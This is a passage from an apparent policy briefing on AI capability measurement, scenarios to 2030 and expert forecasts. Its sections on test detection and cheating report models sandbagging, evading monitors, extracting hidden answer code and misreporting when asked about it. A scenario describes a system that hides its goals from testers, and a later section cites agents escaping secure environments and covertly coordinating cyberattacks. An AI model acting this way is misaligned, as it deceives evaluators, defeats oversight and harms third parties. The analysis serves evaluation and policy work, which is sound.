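The computing budget matters even more. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million of them so that it could compare old and new models fairly. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models from the past year also became about 60% steeper, which would cut an original doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

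The cap distorts the trend because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a person an hour can require millions of tokens from an agent, and a week's work can require billions. A low cap therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, and those tasks separate the newest models from older ones. No model completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

There was a reason for the original limit. As AISI explained in March 2026, older models tended to get stuck, so giving them more tokens mostly added cost. Newer models can use the extra tokens to check their work and recover from mistakes. The benefit varies by task, and more tokens made little difference on a test of health questions.

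AISI now tests models at several token budgets and wants evaluators to publish a curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score. The budget would also matter in a law. If a rule applied to any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours on AISI's cyber tasks, the best models in mid-2026 would have been covered when tested with 50 million tokens but not with 2.5 million. The most useful budget for judging risk is probably the largest that a plausible attacker could afford, which may not be very large. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest successful attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

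### Models that recognise or cheat on a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. For its trends report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models detected the test and acted differently. AISI also showed that models can sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors.

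Hiding a test from a capable model is hard. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that worked out, from inside its closed test environment, that AISI was running it. Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity, which worked well on small models but less well on a larger one with a complicated task.

Cheating has the opposite effect and can make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) found so much of it in GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a time horizon. The model had, for example, extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

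- about 11 hours if it counted them as failures
- about 71 hours if it left them out
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible way to assess one model, but an evaluator who uses the trend in place of a failed measurement cannot then count that model as evidence that the trend has continued. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post, although METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

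The main remedy is to read the records of what the model did, not only its score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI staff review the records by hand for all published capability results, with an automated monitor to help them find suspicious behaviour. Every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, and asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, searched its own old records and found models that had looked up solutions on the internet. These reviews make the scores more trustworthy, but they take time, and AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators with less of it.

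### From a test score to real harm

Even an accurate score does not show how much damage a model would do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which should make the results more informative.

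Test results on self-replication also call for caution. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves across the internet. Even the best models struggled with the later stages, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves to. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In biology, evaluators can measure the risk more directly by testing people who use AI. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable version, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI also checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence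 of danger than a high score on a biology quiz, though someone who can write workable instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry them out.

Some differences between tests and reality make the tests understate the risk. AISI often cannot retrain a model for a particular purpose or give it the largest possible budget, but a determined attacker may do both. The NCSC took the Zero Energy result seriously despite its limitations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

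Tests without safeguards are also relevant because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap persists, a hacking ability that AISI measures today in a closed model could be available to anyone with enough computing power by the middle of 2027.

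## Scenarios of AI progress to 2030

Scenario exercises describe several internally consistent futures that the evidence leaves open, whereas a trend line projects only one. Officials use these scenarios to test whether a plan would still work if AI progress were slower, faster or more dangerous than they expect.

### How a scenario exercise works

The Government Office for Science has produced two sets of AI scenarios, one in 2023 and one in June 2026, using much the same method. In 2023 its staff began by listing five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that will strongly shape the future of AI but whose outcomes nobody can yet determine. These were how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. They then described two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030.

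Five factors with two extremes each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each. For the 2026 set, the team added job displacement as a sixth factor, because AI can be widely used without people losing their jobs. It also scored every factor in that set from 1 to 5.

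The experts voted for scenarios based on contrast rather than likelihood, so the final five are not a representative sample of possible futures. Having one runaway scenario among the five does not mean there is a 20% chance of runaway progress.

The narratives leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a proposed policy to each one and see how it performs. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. They can also work backwards from a future they want, or add a shock. For example, the Office suggests a shock in which agreed safety checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses.

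### Why scenarios carry no probabilities

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, on the grounds that the future of AI is too uncertain. The experts consulted for it had little confidence in their own predictions. The British scenarios have no probabilities either, and adding them would be hard. The scenarios overlap, and the real future may begin in one and move into another, so the probabilities would not add up to 100%. A detailed scenario is also less likely than any single part of it.

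Scenarios can help officials imagine the damage if AI progress ran out of control, but not judge how likely that is. This is a problem for a minister with a limited budget. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage in that future, but would achieve nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if the chance of that future is above 2%, so the minister needs to know whether the chance is closer to 1% or 10%.

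One way round this is to look for measures that help in every scenario. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of the 2023 set, identified three: reducing bias in models, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. Few people would object to any of them. This approach would exclude an expensive rule aimed at one dangerous future, even if that future were fairly likely.

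In practice, people still judge how likely scenarios are. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed AI would be advanced and dropped the two in which progress slows. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of a Canadian workshop, argues that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan for human-level AI even if the chance of it within five years were only 5%. At 5%, the £1 billion programme above would prevent £2.5 billion of damage on average, and stating the probability openly at least lets others dispute it.

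### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD scenarios differ mainly in the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues rate the AI in each scenario on nine indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

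The table also gives AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030, which Hobbs and colleagues projected from METR's data.

| Scenario | Scores in 2030 | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 to 3 | Levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2 to 4 | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
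| Progress Continues | 3 to 4 | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Five decades of faster computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | 4 to 5 | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so a "day" here is 24 hours of work. Two days equal six eight-hour working days, and 24 days equal 72.

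They call the 10% figure in the last scenario "relatively arbitrary", and the scenario's arrival date depends heavily on it. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

Their case for keeping all four scenarios starts with computing power. The amount developers use to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and estimates suggest this could continue until 2030. The largest training run would then use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. It might also draw six gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 that all data centres in the United States were using, so power could become the first serious limit.

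More computing power may also bring smaller gains than before. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in 2025, yet users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o that was probably much smaller. However, GPT-4.5 did substantially better on a range of tests, and many users never ask questions that would reveal the difference.

Developers have also made progress by training models to reason step by step. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the gains may not carry over to other work. Progress could continue or accelerate if they do, or if AI begins to speed up its own development, but it could slow or stall if they don't and developers find no new source of improvement.

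The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted described AI in 2030 in terms that matched the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not exclude any of the four scenarios. A scenario may still be very unlikely even if the evidence cannot exclude it.

### The British scenarios

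The Government Office for Science also varies the pace of progress, but gives as much attention to who controls AI and what people do with it. The table shows its scores for 2030. A high score is good on security and cooperation, but on job displacement it means AI mostly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
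| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts where a computer can check the result, but people remain better at open-ended work such as strategy and negotiation. The two scenarios have almost identical technology but very different consequences. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, criminals use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

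AI progress stays rapid in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, can do most of what a remote worker does, and completes projects that might take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people still oversee most of this work and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace staff on a large scale, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones.

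In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race, and give it control of critical systems.

More capable AI isn't always more dangerous in these scenarios. Augmented Growth has much more capable AI than Open Frontier, but it scores 5 for security while Open Frontier scores 2. The difference comes largely from how open the models are and whether countries cooperate.

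The 2023 scenarios were harsher. The Government Office for Science prepared them quickly for the Bletchley summit and warned that it might have missed some evidence. It deliberately avoided any largely benign scenario, because the scenarios excluded government action and most of the experts thought such action necessary. This made the set a demanding but lopsided test, since a safety rule will usually look worthwhile if officials test it only against futures full of accidents and misuse.

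The main correction is Augmented Growth, which replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario in which capable but erratic open models caused serious harm. The Office moved the older scenario's themes into Take-Off. Take-Off has a security score of 1, compared with 4 for its closest predecessor, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Open Frontier developed from AI "Wild West", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. A score of 1 in the new set still represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the lower score does not mean the Office now expects weaker AI.

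Augmented Growth, however, turns out well partly because allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents. The scenarios exclude intervention by the British government but not by others, so this one is not evidence that AI would be safe if governments left it alone.

### The Canadian workshop

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). That gives 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations, from which they chose five:

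- AI Stall: AI stays near its present level and people can control it.
- Precarious Precipice: AI is advanced but not yet at human level, and society is vulnerable because it relies on it.
- Hypercompetition: two or more actors each control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.
- Hyperpower: a single actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

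Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that superintelligence could be controlled, but they included two scenarios in which it is because some companies and policymakers are hoping for that outcome. They left out AI that is only human-level because, they reasoned, developers could run many fast copies of it and would soon reach superintelligence. That step is debatable, since in the British scenarios shortages of computing power restrict how widely people can use even very capable systems.

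They also make much stronger recommendations than those in the OECD or British documents, calling on governments to prevent anyone from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. This is partly because three of the five scenarios include a superintelligence. The summary does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant, so it is not a statement of Canadian policy.

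### Which scenarios already look too slow

Hobbs and colleagues based their scenarios on evidence up to October 2025. By December 2026, the Progress Stalls scenario had already proved wrong for software. Its ceiling for 2030 was a four-hour task, but the Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026.

That estimate also exceeded the faster scenarios. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours in August 2025 would have grown to about four hours by February. The accelerating curve gives only slightly more. The longer tasks that METR added in January may explain some of the jump, but probably not all of it, because AISI found a similar acceleration on its own cyber tasks.

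The Progress Slows scenario is technically still possible. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to its endpoint of 48 hours in mid-2030 would mean two doublings in 52 months, or one every 26 months, compared with one every 4.2 months in METR's recent data. Even the Progress Continues scenario now requires a slowdown, to one doubling roughly every nine months. At the recent pace, AI would reach that scenario's 2030 level in software by early 2028.

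But software is one of the fastest-moving fields. Hobbs and colleagues found that the length of time AI could drive without human help doubled only every 20 months. AI could therefore be well ahead of the Progress Continues scenario in programming while still closer to Progress Slows in robotics.

The British scenarios are newer, but Slow Burn and Open Frontier already look too slow in the same fields. By 2030, AI in both scenarios can complete software and cyber security tasks that would take an experienced person days. In May 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days, and AI has since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. For these scenarios to be right about software, progress would have to slow almost immediately, rather than after 2028 as the Office assumed.

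In both, AI also struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which is too pessimistic for mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems by 2025, and AI has gone much further since.

The social side of these scenarios is still uncertain. Companies may hesitate to give AI much autonomy however well it does on tests, as in Slow Burn. In mid-2026, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. That is closer to Open Frontier than to Transformation Economy, where the gap is about 18 months. Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off all remain possible, and a minister planning for 2030 should give these three the most weight.

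### Testing a compute threshold

The following test is the author's illustration, not part of the British exercise. Suppose Parliament requires developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities before offering it in Britain, but only if they trained it with more than a set amount of computing power. California's law also uses a compute threshold. Suppose too that the British threshold covers only the largest training runs of late 2026 and that Parliament never changes it.

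| Scenario | Whom the duty would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The few developers still training very large models | Companies that build products and agents on existing models |
| Open Frontier | Developers of the largest models, in several countries | Developers of smaller open-weight models, and anyone who removes a model's safeguards |
| Augmented Growth | The US companies that build the leading systems | Developers in countries that evade the shared standards |
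| Transformation Economy | The two US companies that most users rely on | Criminals who use open-weight models, and employers who replace their staff |
| Take-Off | The US partnership that controls the leading systems, once it releases one in Britain | The same partnership while it uses a system internally, and China's state-owned developers |

The duty works best in Augmented Growth, where there are few developers to supervise and Britain's allies want similar checks. In Slow Burn it misses more companies, but the harm they do is mostly limited, such as an agent deleting someone's documents.

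It fails most clearly in the Open Frontier scenario. Businesses there prefer cheaper models that need less computing power, and attackers can adapt a published model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. In its 2025 publication of the earlier scenarios, the Government Office for Science wrote that where highly capable open models exist, effective laws may need to cover any developer or user, not only the original creator. Such a law would be much harder to enforce. Many of the leading models in Open Frontier are also Chinese, and Western regulation has little influence on their developers.

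A fixed threshold would also become a worse guide to danger over time. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a developer in 2030 could match a model that was exactly at the threshold in 2026 with one sixty-fourth of the computing power. If the largest training runs also kept quadrupling every year, they would be 256 times as big by then. The duty would cover more and more large models but still miss new ones as capable as those that prompted it.

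In the Transformation Economy scenario, the duty would be easy to administer because two companies hold nearly the whole market. But Britain depends on those companies, and its access to the best systems may depend on staying close to the United States, so ministers might hesitate to block a release. The duty would also do nothing about mass unemployment, the scenario's main harm.

In Take-Off, a check that applies when a developer offers a model in Britain would come too late. The US government has exclusive access to the leading system for months before allies receive it, and the public waits longer still. By then the system would have gained control of critical infrastructure elsewhere. Parliament could move the check to the start of training, but only the United States could enforce it at that stage. Even then the system might pass, because it is skilled at hiding its goals from its testers.

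## Expert reviews and forecasts

The OECD and British scenarios describe what could happen by 2030 but do not assign probabilities. For probabilities, governments turn to experts, who either review the published research or make their own numerical forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main official review. Its 2026 edition draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that surveys experts and studies how accurate forecasters are.

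### How a review reaches its findings

Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments facing what they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early on weak evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by a British think tank. The writers used research that appeared before December 2025. They compared the studies on each question and described what these had in common, but did not pool the results statistically, as a review of drug trials might.

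Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on how much AI helps people inconclusive, citing mixed results from studies of programmers. Some studies suggested that programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. Another found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was helping. The assessment is fair because the studies covered different people and tasks, but it leaves readers to decide how much weight each study deserves.

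The report draws on many kinds of evidence. For AI-assisted fraud, it relies on documented cases, because there is no systematic data on how common such fraud is. For risks from future systems, it relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Part of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which outsiders can't easily check.

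They express confidence in ordinary words such as "likely" and "plausible", and their introduction does not tie these words to probability ranges as the NCSC does. Some of the resulting statements are hard to prove wrong, such as the finding that progress to 2030 might plausibly slow, continue or accelerate.

The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in words rather than numbers. For example, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses from AI, while others fear much lower employment and wages. It doesn't name or count the economists on either side, so a minister can't tell how widely each view is held. The report's contributors also disagree with each other. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can usefully estimate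 the chance of that.

The many reviewers missed at least one error. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. They then write that at the upper end of these estimates, developers would need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold annual gain compounds to a reduction of about 1,300 times (6^4) over four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times matches annual gains of only about 1.8 to 3.2 times. The error matters for policy because a legal threshold based on computing power would go out of date much sooner at the higher rate.

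### What changed between the editions

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date by the time the UK government published it in January 2025. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note explaining that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had recently thought out of reach. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

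Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. The first, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. No update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition, so by December 2026 the evidence in the latest review was a year old.

The 2026 edition reports large gains in mathematics. Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, when it came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. Two companies' models also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged" because the same systems failed at much easier things, such as counting objects in pictures. A pop-up advertisement could also derail an agent's whole task. In one study, models correctly answered 79%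 of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

The evidence of misuse also grew. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues remained unsure how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back. They were also unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cyber security.

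The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Both editions judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. By 2026, however, models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. The judgement is therefore less reassuring, because it rests partly on the results of such tests.

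Safeguards improved but remained unreliable. Harmful answers became harder to get, but users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues describe using several safeguards together. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of harmful requests and failed independently, one harmful request in 1,000 would get through. In practice, a trick that defeats one safeguard may well defeat another, so the benefit is smaller.

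### What the forecasters expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's main survey, which has the same name. The researchers recruited 339 experts of the kind that policymakers consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. They put the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

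The first three rows below come from the 2025 surveys. The last two come from an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Median expert | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | The median expert saw a one-in-four chance of less than 9% |
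| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 23% of experts expected at least 90% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | A quarter of experts said over 81%, another quarter under 30% |
| Year in which AI can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | Superforecasters said 2028, the public 2037 |
| Year in which most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

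Across the questions that measured both, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone doesn't show how large either one is.

The wording of a question can also shift the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, expert selection and anchoring as weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring is the pull of a number that people have just seen, and it may have affected the forecast for work hours. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that AI assisted 2% of work hours, but a later version of the source suggested about 4%. Someone who had seen the higher figure might have forecast more than 18%.

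A more serious problem arose with a question about the general pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be "rapid". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An answer of 23% could come from someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, or from someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second person thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after this criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

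The question behind the 2050 date defines artificial general intelligence strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median superforecaster said 2047.

Both dates assume that the event happens before 2100, and both groups put the chance of that at 80%. For experts, this makes the overall chance roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The same method gives about a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

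### The earlier dates from company heads

Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of frontier AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, two decades or more before the panel's median. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since a system could match people at most office work without meeting the institute's test in every occupation.

Company heads also have a financial interest in predicting early dates, which help to attract investors and staff. Anthropic recently floated on the stock market, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions. But predicting imminent superhuman AI can invite regulation, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the dates. Company heads also see unreleased models and their companies' spending plans, which most of the panel can't see.

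If inside knowledge were the main reason for the gap, panel members who work in industry should give earlier dates than the academics. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the two groups. This is only weak evidence against the company heads, because "industry" includes many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continued, AI could complete software tasks that take people several hours by 2027, and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes at that success rate, so the first milestone was reached about three months after the forecast was published. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that by November the best models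 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures normally use a 50% success rate, so this does not show that the second milestone has been reached. But if the task length at 80% success grew at the same pace from May, it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, in the spring of 2027.

The institute's panel did worse, although it was forecasting only a few months ahead. Its median forecasts in April and May for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR's May result nearly reached both figures before the survey closed. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass eight hours by about October 2026, whereas the experts' median forecast for that threshold was 2030.

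In mathematics, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts thought AI could not solve problems requiring novel insight. Later, in November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The panel had correctly considered such a result more likely than not by 2040, giving it a 60% chance, but probably expected it much too late. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance amounts to 4% a year, and the proof came about a year after Murphy and colleagues published the forecast.

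Several misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters systematically underestimated progress on problems whose answers a computer or a mathematician can check, though a single early success could be luck. They have started to adjust. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

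The forecasts look more accurate for work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also tested judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Artificial general intelligence in the institute's sense requires such skills, so the missed forecasts in software and mathematics don't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong. They are still a reason to give earlier dates more weight than the panel did.

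Events in the summer of 2026 also cast some doubt on the judgement about loss of control. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another before they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These incidents did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it. But they show that agents can do serious damage well before that point, so a government would have been wrong to read the February finding as general reassurance.

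In a still-unresolved forecast from a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI progress over the next few years would be three times as fast as in 2018–2024, fitting six years of progress into two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures use different baseline periods, so they are not directly comparable.

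### Can the probability of catastrophe guide policy?

Researchers can eventually check forecasts of test scores against results, but they have no record of repeated AI catastrophes from which to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, made this the central point of their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Neither opposes forecasting as such. Narayanan co-authored the panel study, and Kapoor helped write both editions of the safety report.

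In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer uses the frequency of similar events, but nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical laws, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement. They think a government shouldn't use it to justify restricting people's freedom, because citizens who disagree have no way to examine it.

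A forecaster can win tournaments and still be badly wrong about rare disasters. Tournaments commonly score forecasters by squared error, which barely penalizes mistaking one small probability for another. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty for the mistake is (q − p)². Forecasting 60% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01. Forecasting 1% when the truth is 0.1% loses 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, even though a tenfold exaggeration could justify ten times the spending.

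*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion.

Defenders of such estimates reply that a government can't avoid relying on one. The £1 billion programme, for example, is worth funding only if the chance of a runaway future is above 2%. A minister who declines to fund it because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as one who believes the chance is below 2%, but leaves the estimate unstated, so nobody can challenge it.

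This reply is correct about the decision, but it doesn't make the 20% or 0.12% figures any more trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as making society more resilient, and oppose restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the risk is high. But a government that adopts only the measures they favour is also relying on an estimate, because it assumes the risk is too low to justify more burdensome ones.

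How much the dispute matters depends on how burdensome the measure is. In a country of 69 million people, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% implies about 83,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. That would justify a light requirement, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, provided it had a reasonable chance of helping. A halt to frontier development would sacrifice large medical and economic benefits, so the difference between 0.12% and 20% could decide whether it is justified.

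## Evidence on AI that helps to build AI

Forecasters usually estimate how fast AI will improve from how fast it has improved so far. Automating AI research makes past progress a less reliable guide, because a better model can help a company build its successor sooner, so progress may speed up.

Uncertainty about AI that helps to build AI affects trend lines, scenarios and surveys. METR's trend line starts in 2019, when people did nearly all AI research themselves. The OECD's accelerating scenario allows for a speed-up, but its writers chose the rate more or less arbitrarily. Experts have no earlier case of a technology that did its own research, so nobody knows whether people who are good at forecasting other things would be good at forecasting this.

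### A doubling time that shrinks

Suppose the efficiency of AI software, meaning what the software can do with a fixed amount of computing power, doubles in six months. If a bottleneck such as limited computing power for experiments holds the pace steady, every later doubling also takes six months. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the first four take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months.

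| Efficiency compared with today | Month reached at a constant pace | Month reached if each doubling takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 12 | 10.8 |
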